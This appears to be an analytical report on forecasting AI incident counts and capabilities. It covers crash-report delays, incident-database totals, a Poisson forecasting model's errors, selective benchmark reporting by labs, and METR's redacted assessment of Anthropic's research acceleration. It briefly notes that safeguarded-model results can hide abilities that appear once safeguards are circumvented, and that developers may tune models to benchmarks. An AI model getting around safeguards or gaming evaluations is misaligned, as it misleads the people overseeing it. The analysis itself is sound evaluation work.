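In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into reports that Tesla had submitted "several months or more" after the crashes. The rules had generally required the company to report a crash within one or five days of learning of it (Claims Journal, 2025). Tesla told the agency that the delays were due to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

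NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, lists 123 crash reports with potentially worrying delays. The agency asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash, because a long gap between a crash and its report does not by itself prove that Tesla missed a deadline. If a faulty component stopped a car from sending its data, the reporting period might not have started until Tesla learned of the crash some other way. Tesla gave the source of some reports as an "Internal Data Process Review".

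Tesla seems to have filed some of the late reports in batches, since the list includes several runs of seven consecutive report numbers. Batches can create a false trend. Suppose a company has 30 reportable crashes a month, and a technical fault delays the reports of 10 of them each month for six months. A count by filing date would show 20 reports a month during that time and, if the company then files the whole backlog at once, 90 in the seventh month. An analyst might blame a software update for the jump, although the number of crashes never changed. A correction based on other manufacturers' recent delays would miss a problem that affects only one company.

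Reporting delays are easier to spot in NHTSA's public files than in the AI Incident Database. The files give the month of each crash and the date of the first report, so forecasters can calculate each company's delays and count crashes by the month they happened. If one company's delays suddenly rose, forecasters would have reason to treat its recent totals as incomplete.

Filing dates cannot reveal crashes that a company never reported. NHTSA wrote that it had received information alleging that customers had told Tesla about crashes with its driver-assistance software engaged, and that those crashes might be missing from the federal data. The agency asked Tesla to search its complaint and warranty records back to August 2021 and list every reportable crash it had not reported.

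## How accurate are forecasts of AI incident counts?

Mandatory crash reports cover only one industry, so forecasts of AI incidents as a whole have to use totals from news-based databases. Only one such forecasting method seems to have published accuracy scores. When its builders tested it on past years, it missed by about 11% on average. Its first real forecast, for 2025, was 10% to 25% too low, depending on which version of the 2025 total is used.

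Incident forecasting is established in other safety-critical fields, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but researchers studying AI incidents have mostly looked for causes and recurring types of harm.

### Several totals for the same year

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025 and 233 for 2024, an increase of 55%. Neither total is final, because late reports can still be added. The 2025 edition also gave 233 for 2024, so that figure probably dates from early 2025. If so, the comparison is fairer than it looks, because both totals had only a few months to gain late reports.

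Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the Index's series about once a year. A forecaster who downloads the chart just before an update gets totals that are a year old.

From May through July 2026, after the Index appeared in April, the database added 41 incidents dated 2025. If the Index counts incidents by the date they happened, the 2025 total had reached about 403 by the end of July.

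The forecasting model used a third version, with 215 incidents for 2024. Its builders collected their data later than the Index did, so late reports can't explain their lower total. They combined the database with a separate file of risk labels from MIT, and incidents without a label may have been left out.

Other sources differ much more. The OECD's monitor averaged 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, about 11 times the AI Incident Database's rate for 2025. In a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents inside businesses may therefore have become more frequent without spreading to more businesses, although such a survey is a poor measure of deepfake scams or chatbot harms to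 private users.

### How the model works

A team from a forecasting hackathon published the model in November 2025. At its core is Poisson regression, which fits a growth curve to yearly counts. Leaving out some refinements, the equation is

**log(expected incidents) = a + b × year + c × years since 2021**

The last term is zero up to 2021 and lets the growth rate change after that. Because the equation predicts a logarithm, each extra year multiplies the expected total by the same factor. The team also gave recent years more weight and stopped the forecast from dipping in its first year. The median forecasts rise by about 45% a year, from 302 incidents in 2025 to 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030.

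The 2025 forecast also uses the number of incidents already counted that year. The model divides that number by the share of a year's incidents that had usually happened by the same month. If five-sixths of incidents usually happen by the end of October, 250 incidents by then give a forecast of 300 for the year.

The team estimated uncertainty by running many simulations with different growth rates and random variation in the counts. Random variation alone would add little uncertainty. If the true average were 302, a Poisson count would fall between about 273 and 331 nine times out of ten. The width of the intervals therefore depends mostly on how uncertain the team assumed growth to be.

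### The test on past years

To test the model, the team forecast the incident count for each year from 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. They compared the results with a simple baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | Within about 3 of the outcome |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
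| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | **15.7** | **26.4** |

The baseline was closer than the model in 2022 and 2023, so the model's entire advantage comes from 2024. The baseline is also easy to beat when counts are rising fast, because a three-year average lags behind. Repeating the previous year's growth rate would have given 149 × 149/98 = 227 for 2024, a miss of 12 compared with the model's 11.

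The team's reported root mean squared error understates the model's advantage over the baseline. They calculated it separately for each year, which made it the same as the mean absolute error, 15.7. Across all three years together, it is 18.4 for the model and about 34 for the baseline. The baseline's figure is much higher because this measure penalises large misses more heavily, and the baseline had one very large miss.

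The model's 90% intervals contained all three outcomes because the team had adjusted them on those same three years. A narrower setting missed the 2023 outcome, so the team widened the intervals until they contained all three. Even without this adjustment, three years would be weak evidence. Intervals that each had only a 70% chance of containing the outcome would contain all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

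The test also used hindsight in two ways. The team trained on the late-2025 version of the database, so the forecast for 2024 started from a 2023 total that included reports added later. They also added the change in growth at 2021 after seeing that counts rose faster after that. Someone forecasting 2022 from data up to 2021 would have had little reason to add that change.

A fairer test would use the database's weekly snapshots, which go back to March 2021. A forecast for 2024 could use the snapshot from the first week of that year. The 2023 count in that snapshot would have been lower, so the model would probably have forecast fewer than 204 incidents and missed by more.

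### The forecast for 2025

The model's median for 2025 was 302. How far it missed depends on the version of the outcome:

| Version of the 2025 total | Incidents | Model too low by |
|---|---|---|
| Index total, reduced to match the model's narrower data (362 × 215/233) | 334 | 32 (10%) |
| Index total | 362 | 60 (17%) |
| Index total plus the 41 incidents added from May through July 2026 | 403 | 101 (25%) |

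The first row uses the assumption most favorable to the model, which is that the team's data would miss the same share of incidents in 2025 as in 2024.

Even a 10% miss is disappointing for a forecast made in November, when most of the year had passed. The team switched off the partial-year adjustment when testing the model on past years, so those forecasts did not have this advantage. Repeating the previous year's growth would have given 215 × 215/149 = 310, which is slightly closer than the model's forecast whichever version of the outcome is used.

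Late reports probably explain part of the forecast error. Suppose that 300 incidents had happened by the end of October, and that five-sixths of a year's incidents usually happen by then. Dividing 300 by five-sixths gives a full-year total of 360. If the database had recorded only 252 of the 300, the same calculation would give 302. Using the usual share doesn't correct for the missing reports, because that share comes from past years whose late reports have already arrived. The team recognised that the partial count was too low and proposed to estimate the reporting delay from the weekly snapshots.

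The database's recent pace also pointed to a higher total. It logged 101 entries from August through October 2025, according to Atherton, which is a rate of about 400 a year, although some of those incidents would have happened in earlier years.

The median forecast of 438 incidents for 2026 does not look too high so far. The database added 466 entries from August 2025 through July 2026, with quarterly totals of 101, 108, 109 and 148. Many of these entries are for incidents from earlier years, but 2026 incidents will also continue to be added long after the year ends.

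### "6 to 11 times" by 2030

The team's headline forecast was that yearly incidents could increase 6- to 11-fold by 2030. They calculated this range by dividing both ends of their 90% interval for 2030, about 1,250 to 2,500, by 215. They described 215 as the 2025 figure, but it is their total for 2024, and their median for 2025 was 302. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the ten months to October 2025 had already passed the 2024 total, so 215 can't have been right for the full year.

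| Starting total | Lower end (1,250) | Median (1,902) | Upper end (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 (recorded for 2024) | 5.8 times | 8.8 times | 11.6 times |
| 302 (model's median for 2025) | 4.1 times | 6.3 times | 8.3 times |
| 362 (Index total for 2025) | 3.5 times | 5.3 times | 6.9 times |

With the Index's total as the baseline, the predicted increase is roughly 3.5 to 7 times instead of "6 to 11 times". The forecast number of incidents in 2030 is unchanged, but much of the predicted growth had already happened when the team published the forecast.

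The interval is also narrow for a five-year forecast. Reaching it from 302 incidents requires average growth of between 33% and 53% a year. If growth slowed to 20% a year, there would be about 750 incidents in 2030, or 900 starting from 362, both far below the interval's lower end. Growth could slow that much without AI becoming any safer, for example if the database's few editors could not keep up. The team acknowledges that the model assumes endless growth, whereas incidents would probably level off once AI adoption did.

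The forecasts for individual types of harm have even less support, because the published test scored only the totals. Malicious use, the largest category, falls from 83 incidents in 2024 to 76 in 2025 and then rises ninefold to 691 in 2030. The team recommends directing policy towards the fastest-growing categories, but the test doesn't show that the model can identify them.

### Other forecasts

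Abraham and colleagues used three models to forecast deepfake incidents over twelve months. The models predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month, or between 31 and 197 over the year. The highest forecast was about six times the lowest, a far larger difference than the one between the competing totals for 2025. The paper gives no accuracy scores for these forecasts, but its data end in September 2025, so there should now be enough later data to calculate them.

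Prediction platforms have added little evidence on accuracy. The crowd forecast of medical AI incidents on Good Judgment Open was only a day old. Each of the five answers had started at 20%, so a few early participants could have produced the forecast.

Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* is about a single disaster that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In early 2025, the median of 135 forecasters was 75% and their mean was 64%. The news would almost certainly cover 100 deaths, so missing reports matter less here than for a yearly count. Deciding whether an AI malfunction caused the deaths could be much harder. A 75% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't, but one outcome is little evidence of the forecasters' general accuracy.

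### Forecasting harm per use instead

Mengesha and colleagues suggest distinguishing growing use from growing danger by classifying trends in exposure and in harm per use. They suggest leaving these trends unclassified when the evidence is too weak.

The analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The next step is to estimate total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available:

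| Tier | Method | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Complete data exist, such as crash filings |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | No single source is complete |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Public figures can't support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Abstain | Experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. The two trends together then give one of four trajectories:

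| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

Total harm can still rise under "Mitigating", as it did in their chatbot study.

Besides chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues studied three cases of deliberate misuse. They abstained from classifying two of them, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported. They could classify the third, voice-clone fraud, only by using a broad population as the measure of exposure, though the number of people fraudsters targeted would have been more relevant.

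The method describes a past change and is not yet a forecast. Analysts could turn it into one by assigning probabilities to next year's trajectories before the data are available. A yearly comparison would still miss a spike that reversed within the year.

### How two harms became 110,000

Such an estimate can go wrong when it relies on a database, as it did in the self-harm case. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many harms each one covered. The estimated number of harms rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

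Both entries for 2024 were individual suicides. The 12 for 2025 were a mixture:

- six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts
- three safety tests in which researchers drew harmful answers from chatbots
- three composite reports, which described a general problem: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a study of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm

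The OpenAI statement and the persona study account for almost the whole jump. The paper doesn't divide the total between them, but they appear to have contributed round numbers of 10,000 to 110,000, leaving only about 14 to 25 harms for the other ten entries. Counting only individual cases, the increase is from two to six.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the database count as a lower bound on harm, but the OpenAI statement is a poor basis for one. It concerns users who show signs of suicidal thoughts and doesn't establish how many of them received a harmful answer. The jump also depends on when OpenAI chose to publish the figure, which was October 2025. If the company had published it a year earlier, the same database might have shown a steep fall in harm.

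Their main estimate of harmful responses, which rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, does not use this count. They say the two point in the same direction, but this agreement is weak confirmation because both rely on OpenAI's October 2025 publication.

The estimated fall in harm per conversation also depends on OpenAI's comparisons of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues used them to estimate that ChatGPT gave undesired answers in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They then applied those rates to every company's chatbots.

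If ChatGPT had 60% of all use from August 2025 and other companies' chatbots didn't improve at all, a rough recalculation gives about 5.3 million harmful responses in 2025. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but by about a quarter instead of 45%. This result still relies on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT.

Mengesha and colleagues' simulation allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gave probabilities of 58.6% for Mitigating, 9.8% for Escalating and 31.6% for Unclassifiable. Recalculating from those factors alone gives about 82%, 14% and 4%, so the published figures seem to include a further allowance for uncertainty. Some extra caution is reasonable because the results depend so much on one company's data.

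### Incidents relative to AI usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, applies the same idea to frontier AI as a whole. Frontier AI has no equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so the report instead compares the growth of two indices, each starting at 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: generative and frontier AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's reports on harmful content, and Anthropic's harmful content reports combined with its account bans. The usage index averages Gemini users, ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, with spending given double weight.

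By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3. Incidents relative to usage had therefore fallen by 80%.

Trout and colleagues tested whether this fall depended on their choice of series. With any one series left out, the ratio still fell by between 69% and 89%. It fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two series. In the other version, which left out the database and the lawsuits and so used only the companies' own reports, the ratio rose sharply. They attributed this rise partly to missing data for 2023.

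Those gaps may also affect the main result. Removing one of four series can raise a simple average by at most a third, but removing the AI Incident Database raised the incident index by 58%, from 3.77 to 5.94. The size of the fall therefore seems to depend partly on how the calculation handles missing years.

Leaving out series also can't reveal a bias that most of them share, and Trout and colleagues list several biases:

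- Changing press attention affects the database. They suspect that fading coverage of routine failures matters most, which would make the fall in the ratio look too large.
- Company reports rise when a company gets better at detecting misuse. They also include harms that the company prevented, so they may make the fall look too small.
- Lawsuits depend on the legal market as well as on harm, and most of the recorded ones are American.
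- The usage measures mostly reflect consumers. The volume of processed text has also grown because newer models generate far more of it per question, and because Google added AI to its search engine.

They call the incident index a weak measure of how often AI goes wrong and consider three yearly data points too few to establish a statistical trend.

Under-reporting could explain the whole 80% fall only if the chance of an incident being recorded had dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level, for example from 10% to 2%. That seems unlikely across lawsuits, news and company reports in only two years, so usage has probably grown faster than incidents. The size of the gap is very uncertain. In the only comparison that uses the same company for incidents and usage, OpenAI's reports and moderation actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so reports and actions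 per message fell by only about 12%.

This uncertainty would carry over into any forecast of incident counts based on usage. The usage index grew about 4.4-fold a year, while the ratio fell by about 56% a year. If both trends continued, incidents would grow 1.9-fold a year. If the ratio instead fell by 12% a year, the rate calculated from OpenAI's own figures, the same growth in usage would make incidents grow 3.9-fold a year. After two years, the second forecast would be about four times the first.

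## How does selective reporting by AI labs affect capability forecasts?

Capability forecasts rely on test scores, and AI labs choose which models to test, how to run each test, and which of their own scores to publish. These choices can distort the apparent trend even when every published score is correct. Forecasters who try to adjust for this can overcorrect, as some did in 2025 when they expected labs to withhold high scores on a cybersecurity benchmark.

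### How a correct score can mislead

Suppose a new model gains 10 points on five benchmarks and nothing on five others. Its average gain is 5 points, but if the developer publishes only the first five results, forecasters will see an average gain of 10. Developers may also work hardest on the benchmarks they advertise, which can make those scores rise faster than the skills they are supposed to measure. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic often puts SWE-Bench Verified first in its announcements, and some people's job is to raise models' scores on it.

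A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each try has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7⁵). A trend line that joins one developer's single-try score to another's best-of-five score will show an increase in ability that didn't happen.

Some developers try several versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists this practice among the known problems with capability reporting. If ten versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about 3 points, the highest of the ten scores will be 4 to 5 points too high on average.

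Selective reporting can instead lead forecasters to underestimate dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers sometimes report results only for models with safeguards in place. Readers can then mistake a refusal to answer for an inability to answer, and the model may prove more dangerous than the results suggested once someone gets around the safeguards.

The format of a test can also hide progress. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1. The test asked for the single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which a model must pick out every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compare the results:

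| Version of the virology test | o1 | o3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the one correct answer (OpenAI) | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Pick all the correct answers (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

Both models may have reached the practical ceiling of the easier version. A forecaster with only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that progress in virology had stopped. The figures were misleading, but there is no sign that OpenAI concealed anything, since SecureBio's advice came out after the o3 report and OpenAI could not have followed it.

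Forecasters can also go wrong by using a central estimate without its uncertainty. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, rates models by how long a person would take to do the programming tasks they can complete. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, twice the figure for a model released two months earlier. If the figure kept doubling every two months, it would reach 384 hours by December. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the model could have been slightly worse than the earlier one or eleven times as good. METR published the interval and its staff warned that the measurement was extremely noisy, but a forecaster who copied only the 12-hour estimate would have missed this uncertainty.

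### How often can anyone check a developer's score?

Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's score with another party's score for the same model and benchmark. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the data, 98.2% had results from only one party.

Most of those lone results probably come from outsiders, such as leaderboards that test many models, rather than developers. The developer was the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 15.1% on agentic ones, which test whether a model can carry out long tasks by itself. Forecasters ask most often about agentic benchmarks, such as SWE-Bench, where this share is highest.

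Only 180 pairs, less than 0.4%, had results from both the model's developer and a third party. Reuel and colleagues checked whether these results came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the length limit on answers and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Third parties reported 16.6% of these settings, and developers reported 0.0%.

The zero may overstate how often developers omit their settings. Much of the data comes from testing software that can record settings automatically, while developers often publish their scores in announcements and PDFs. If a developer gave the temperature in a footnote that the database didn't capture, the field would still be blank. Either way, a forecaster who relies on such a database can't tell whether two scores came from comparable tests. Every agentic benchmark result in the collection lacked the test plan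 and the limits on the model's work, so a higher score could reflect a better model or looser limits.

Different testers often get different scores. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than their threshold of 5%. They report a much lower rate of disagreement, 7.2%, across all pairs with results from several parties, but in most of those pairs the parties had probably used different measures, so no disagreement could be detected.

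Chance explains only part of the disagreement between reported scores. If a model always gets 60 questions right on a 100-question test, always gets 20 wrong and has even odds on each of the rest, two identical runs would differ by more than 5 points about 8% of the time. Most gaps therefore probably come from differences in how people ran the tests. This may be why OpenAI measured o3 at 24% on FrontierMath and Epoch AI measured it at 18.7%. Detecting strategically reported scores statistically requires many such comparisons, and very few exist.

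### What developers leave out about chemical and biological tests

Developers' reports on dangerous abilities also lack details that a forecaster would need. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should disclose when it tests whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Reed and colleagues then applied it to three model reports from spring 2025. (A model report describes the tests a developer ran on a new model.)

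OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its o3 tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test of Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the criteria were not met for any test. For instance, no developer gave a sample question or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the risk.

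The most harmful omission for forecasting is probably elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing time that testers use to get a model's best performance. None of the three developers described it in full. If a developer puts more effort into elicitation with each new model, scores will rise faster than ability, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase comes from elicitation.

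A missing comparison can hide that an event has already happened. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with earlier Gemini models' scores. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. Someone forecasting when Gemini would match experts on those tests could have given a future date for something that was already true. The virology comparison is rough, however, because the experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

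Reed and colleagues based these findings on three of the most detailed reports available, all published before the checklist existed. Some companies disclosed too little to assess. All three researchers also helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might judge some criteria differently. They have the impression that model reports have become more detailed over time.

STREAM also asks developers to predict how their models will perform in the near future. These predictions would be valuable because developers have seen the unpublished results and because anyone could score the predictions later.

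### The 2025 forecasts and their outcomes

AI Digest's 2025 survey of 421 forecasters shows how much these problems mattered in practice. AI Digest recruited the forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 73% of them reported some professional or academic experience in AI.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start (after o3, if different) | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
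|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The 85.8% figure for OSWorld probably dates from before Epoch AI corrected the outcome from 66.3%.

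The median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was 7 points too high, even though some respondents worked from an outdated starting score of 55%, which should have lowered the forecasts. The organisers updated that score only several weeks after the survey opened. Other respondents argued that labs optimise their models for this benchmark and would therefore push the score close to its maximum.

Epoch AI thinks the arguments for a high score were broadly right and is puzzled that the score wasn't higher. The models it had run had solved 87% of the problems between them, almost exactly the median forecast, but no single model came that close.

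### Expecting labs to hide their results

Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, had the largest forecast error of the five. The best score rose by 47 points, while the median forecaster had expected a rise of 27. Many of those who explained their forecasts thought labs would avoid publishing a high score because it would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks and draw unwelcome scrutiny.

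Suppose a forecaster expects the best model to score 80%, but sees a 40% chance that labs will publish nothing better than the current 35%. Weighting the two outcomes by their probability gives a forecast of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 35 = 62%. If a lab then publishes a score of 82%, her forecast is 20 points too low because she misjudged the labs' willingness to publish, even though her estimate of the model's ability was nearly right.

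The real forecasters may have reasoned differently. Only a few dozen explained their answers, and Epoch AI also found that some people stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extrapolate the existing trend. If the survey had collected separate forecasts for the best score any model would achieve and the best score anyone would publish, researchers could have measured how much each mistake contributed.

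The published score of 82% shows only that fear of scrutiny did not keep it as low as respondents expected. Labs could still have held back better results, such as an unreleased model that scored 90%.

The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI suspects that respondents again overrated the incentive to under-report. But that incentive applied equally to cybersecurity and model autonomy, where the medians were 60% and 65%, so it can't explain why this forecast was so much lower. The more likely reason is that people underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training.

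### Outcomes that depend on who was tested

The close match on RE-Bench is weaker evidence of good forecasting than it seems, because the outcome is based on only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and five of the seven tasks. A score of 0 on a task means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching human experts.

Gemini's average over all seven tasks would have been 0.81 if it had made no progress on the two missing tasks, and 1.24 if it had scored 1.5 on both. The choice of tasks also changes the highest possible score, because some tasks leave more room for improvement than others. That maximum is 1.82 for all seven tasks, but between 1.54 and 2.03 for five, depending on which two are missing.

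Missing tasks can make the outcome too high or too low, but missing models can only make it too low. If Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored 1.3 on the same five tasks, which Epoch AI's comments do not rule out, then the forecasters underestimated progress on RE-Bench too and would look accurate only because nobody published the higher score.

The OSWorld correction later had a similar effect. The OSWorld forecast had looked about as accurate as the one for SWE-Bench Verified, but after the correction it was the second-largest miss in percentage points.

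The persuasion question went unanswered because it depended on OpenAI's risk categories as well as its models, and OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. Question writers can't prevent such changes, but they can name a substitute in advance, such as a result from an outside tester.

Companies can also revise old ratings. In August 2026, Anthropic retroactively changed one of its chemical and biological risk ratings after disclosing that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A forecast scored on the original rating would have relied on a judgement the company no longer held.

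### Stale revenue data or misjudged growth?

On the revenue question, the outdated baseline accounted for about a third of the error for someone who expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to triple. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the old baseline of $4.7 billion. The same growth from the correct baseline of $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, so the outdated baseline accounted for $5.8 billion, or 40%, of the median forecast's $14.4 billion miss. The rest came from underestimating growth.

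Misunderstanding of the question probably explains little. The question was about annualised revenue (the current rate projected over a year), which is higher than the year's total in a fast-growing company. Of 33 respondents who gave reasons, nine were clearly thinking of annualised revenue and only two of the yearly total.

Better data could also have improved the growth estimate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the frontier companies' combined revenue growth at 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. He attributes the increase to Anthropic's growing share of the total, since its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold.

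| Method | Forecast for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Threefold growth from the old baseline | $14.1 billion |
| Threefold growth from the correct baseline | $19.2 billion |
| Repeat of 2024's growth from the correct baseline | $20.5 billion |
| OpenAI up three- to fourfold and Anthropic up tenfold | $25.5–31 billion |
| **Actual** | **$30.4 billion** |

The fourth method leaves out xAI and uses hindsight, because Todd's growth rates include 2025. It still suggests that a correct total was not enough for an accurate forecast. A threefold extrapolation from an up-to-date baseline falls $11.2 billion short, while separate figures for each company could have brought a forecaster close to the actual result.

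Selective reporting also can't explain the survey's largest relative miss, which was on a number AI companies didn't control. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

By late 2026, the gap between public and private evidence had become large enough to affect estimates of how fast AI was improving. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

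In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could examine, which included scores for unreleased models, computing and headcount figures, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores on the index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

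Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in its model report for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In thezvi's view, someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the same rate.

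Those readings lead to different forecasts. Someone who used 1.7 would expect about a tenth less progress over the next year than someone who used 1.9. Someone who believed in a single jump followed by a return to the old rate would expect about half as much progress.

The 1.9 figure also depends on METR's choices of data and method. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that the 1.4 could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae adds that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

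In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model gave much higher estimates, averaging about 12 times their normal productivity. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Figures from 1.4 to 12 were available in the same month, so a company could support almost any account of its progress by choosing which one to publish.

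### What the August risk report left out

Anthropic had described its progress less dramatically in August. In a 186-page risk report covering events up to 15 July, the company did disclose an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products.

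The dispute is about a sentence in the public version, where Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

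A reader of the public sentence could have assumed any value between 1 and 2, and the midpoint, 1.5, is far from 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

The public sentence could still have been true. Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR's headline figure compares current progress with past progress. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the past rate without AI's contribution, so AI would be multiplying the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. This calculation is rough, and METR also found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the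 pace. But it shows why forecasters shouldn't join the August and November figures into one trend. METR's objection to the August wording rests on the stronger evidence in the private report.

Forecasters learned even less from the risk ratings. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", although its models had scored so high on its best tests of research tasks that the tests could not measure further improvement.

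METR (2026) had already criticised the February edition of the report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. One weakness was a staff survey with too few participants and imprecise questions. METR also noted that the edition relied substantially on non-public evidence, so readers could not check the conclusion.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's findings

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR's only safeguard was its right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and which findings depended on it.

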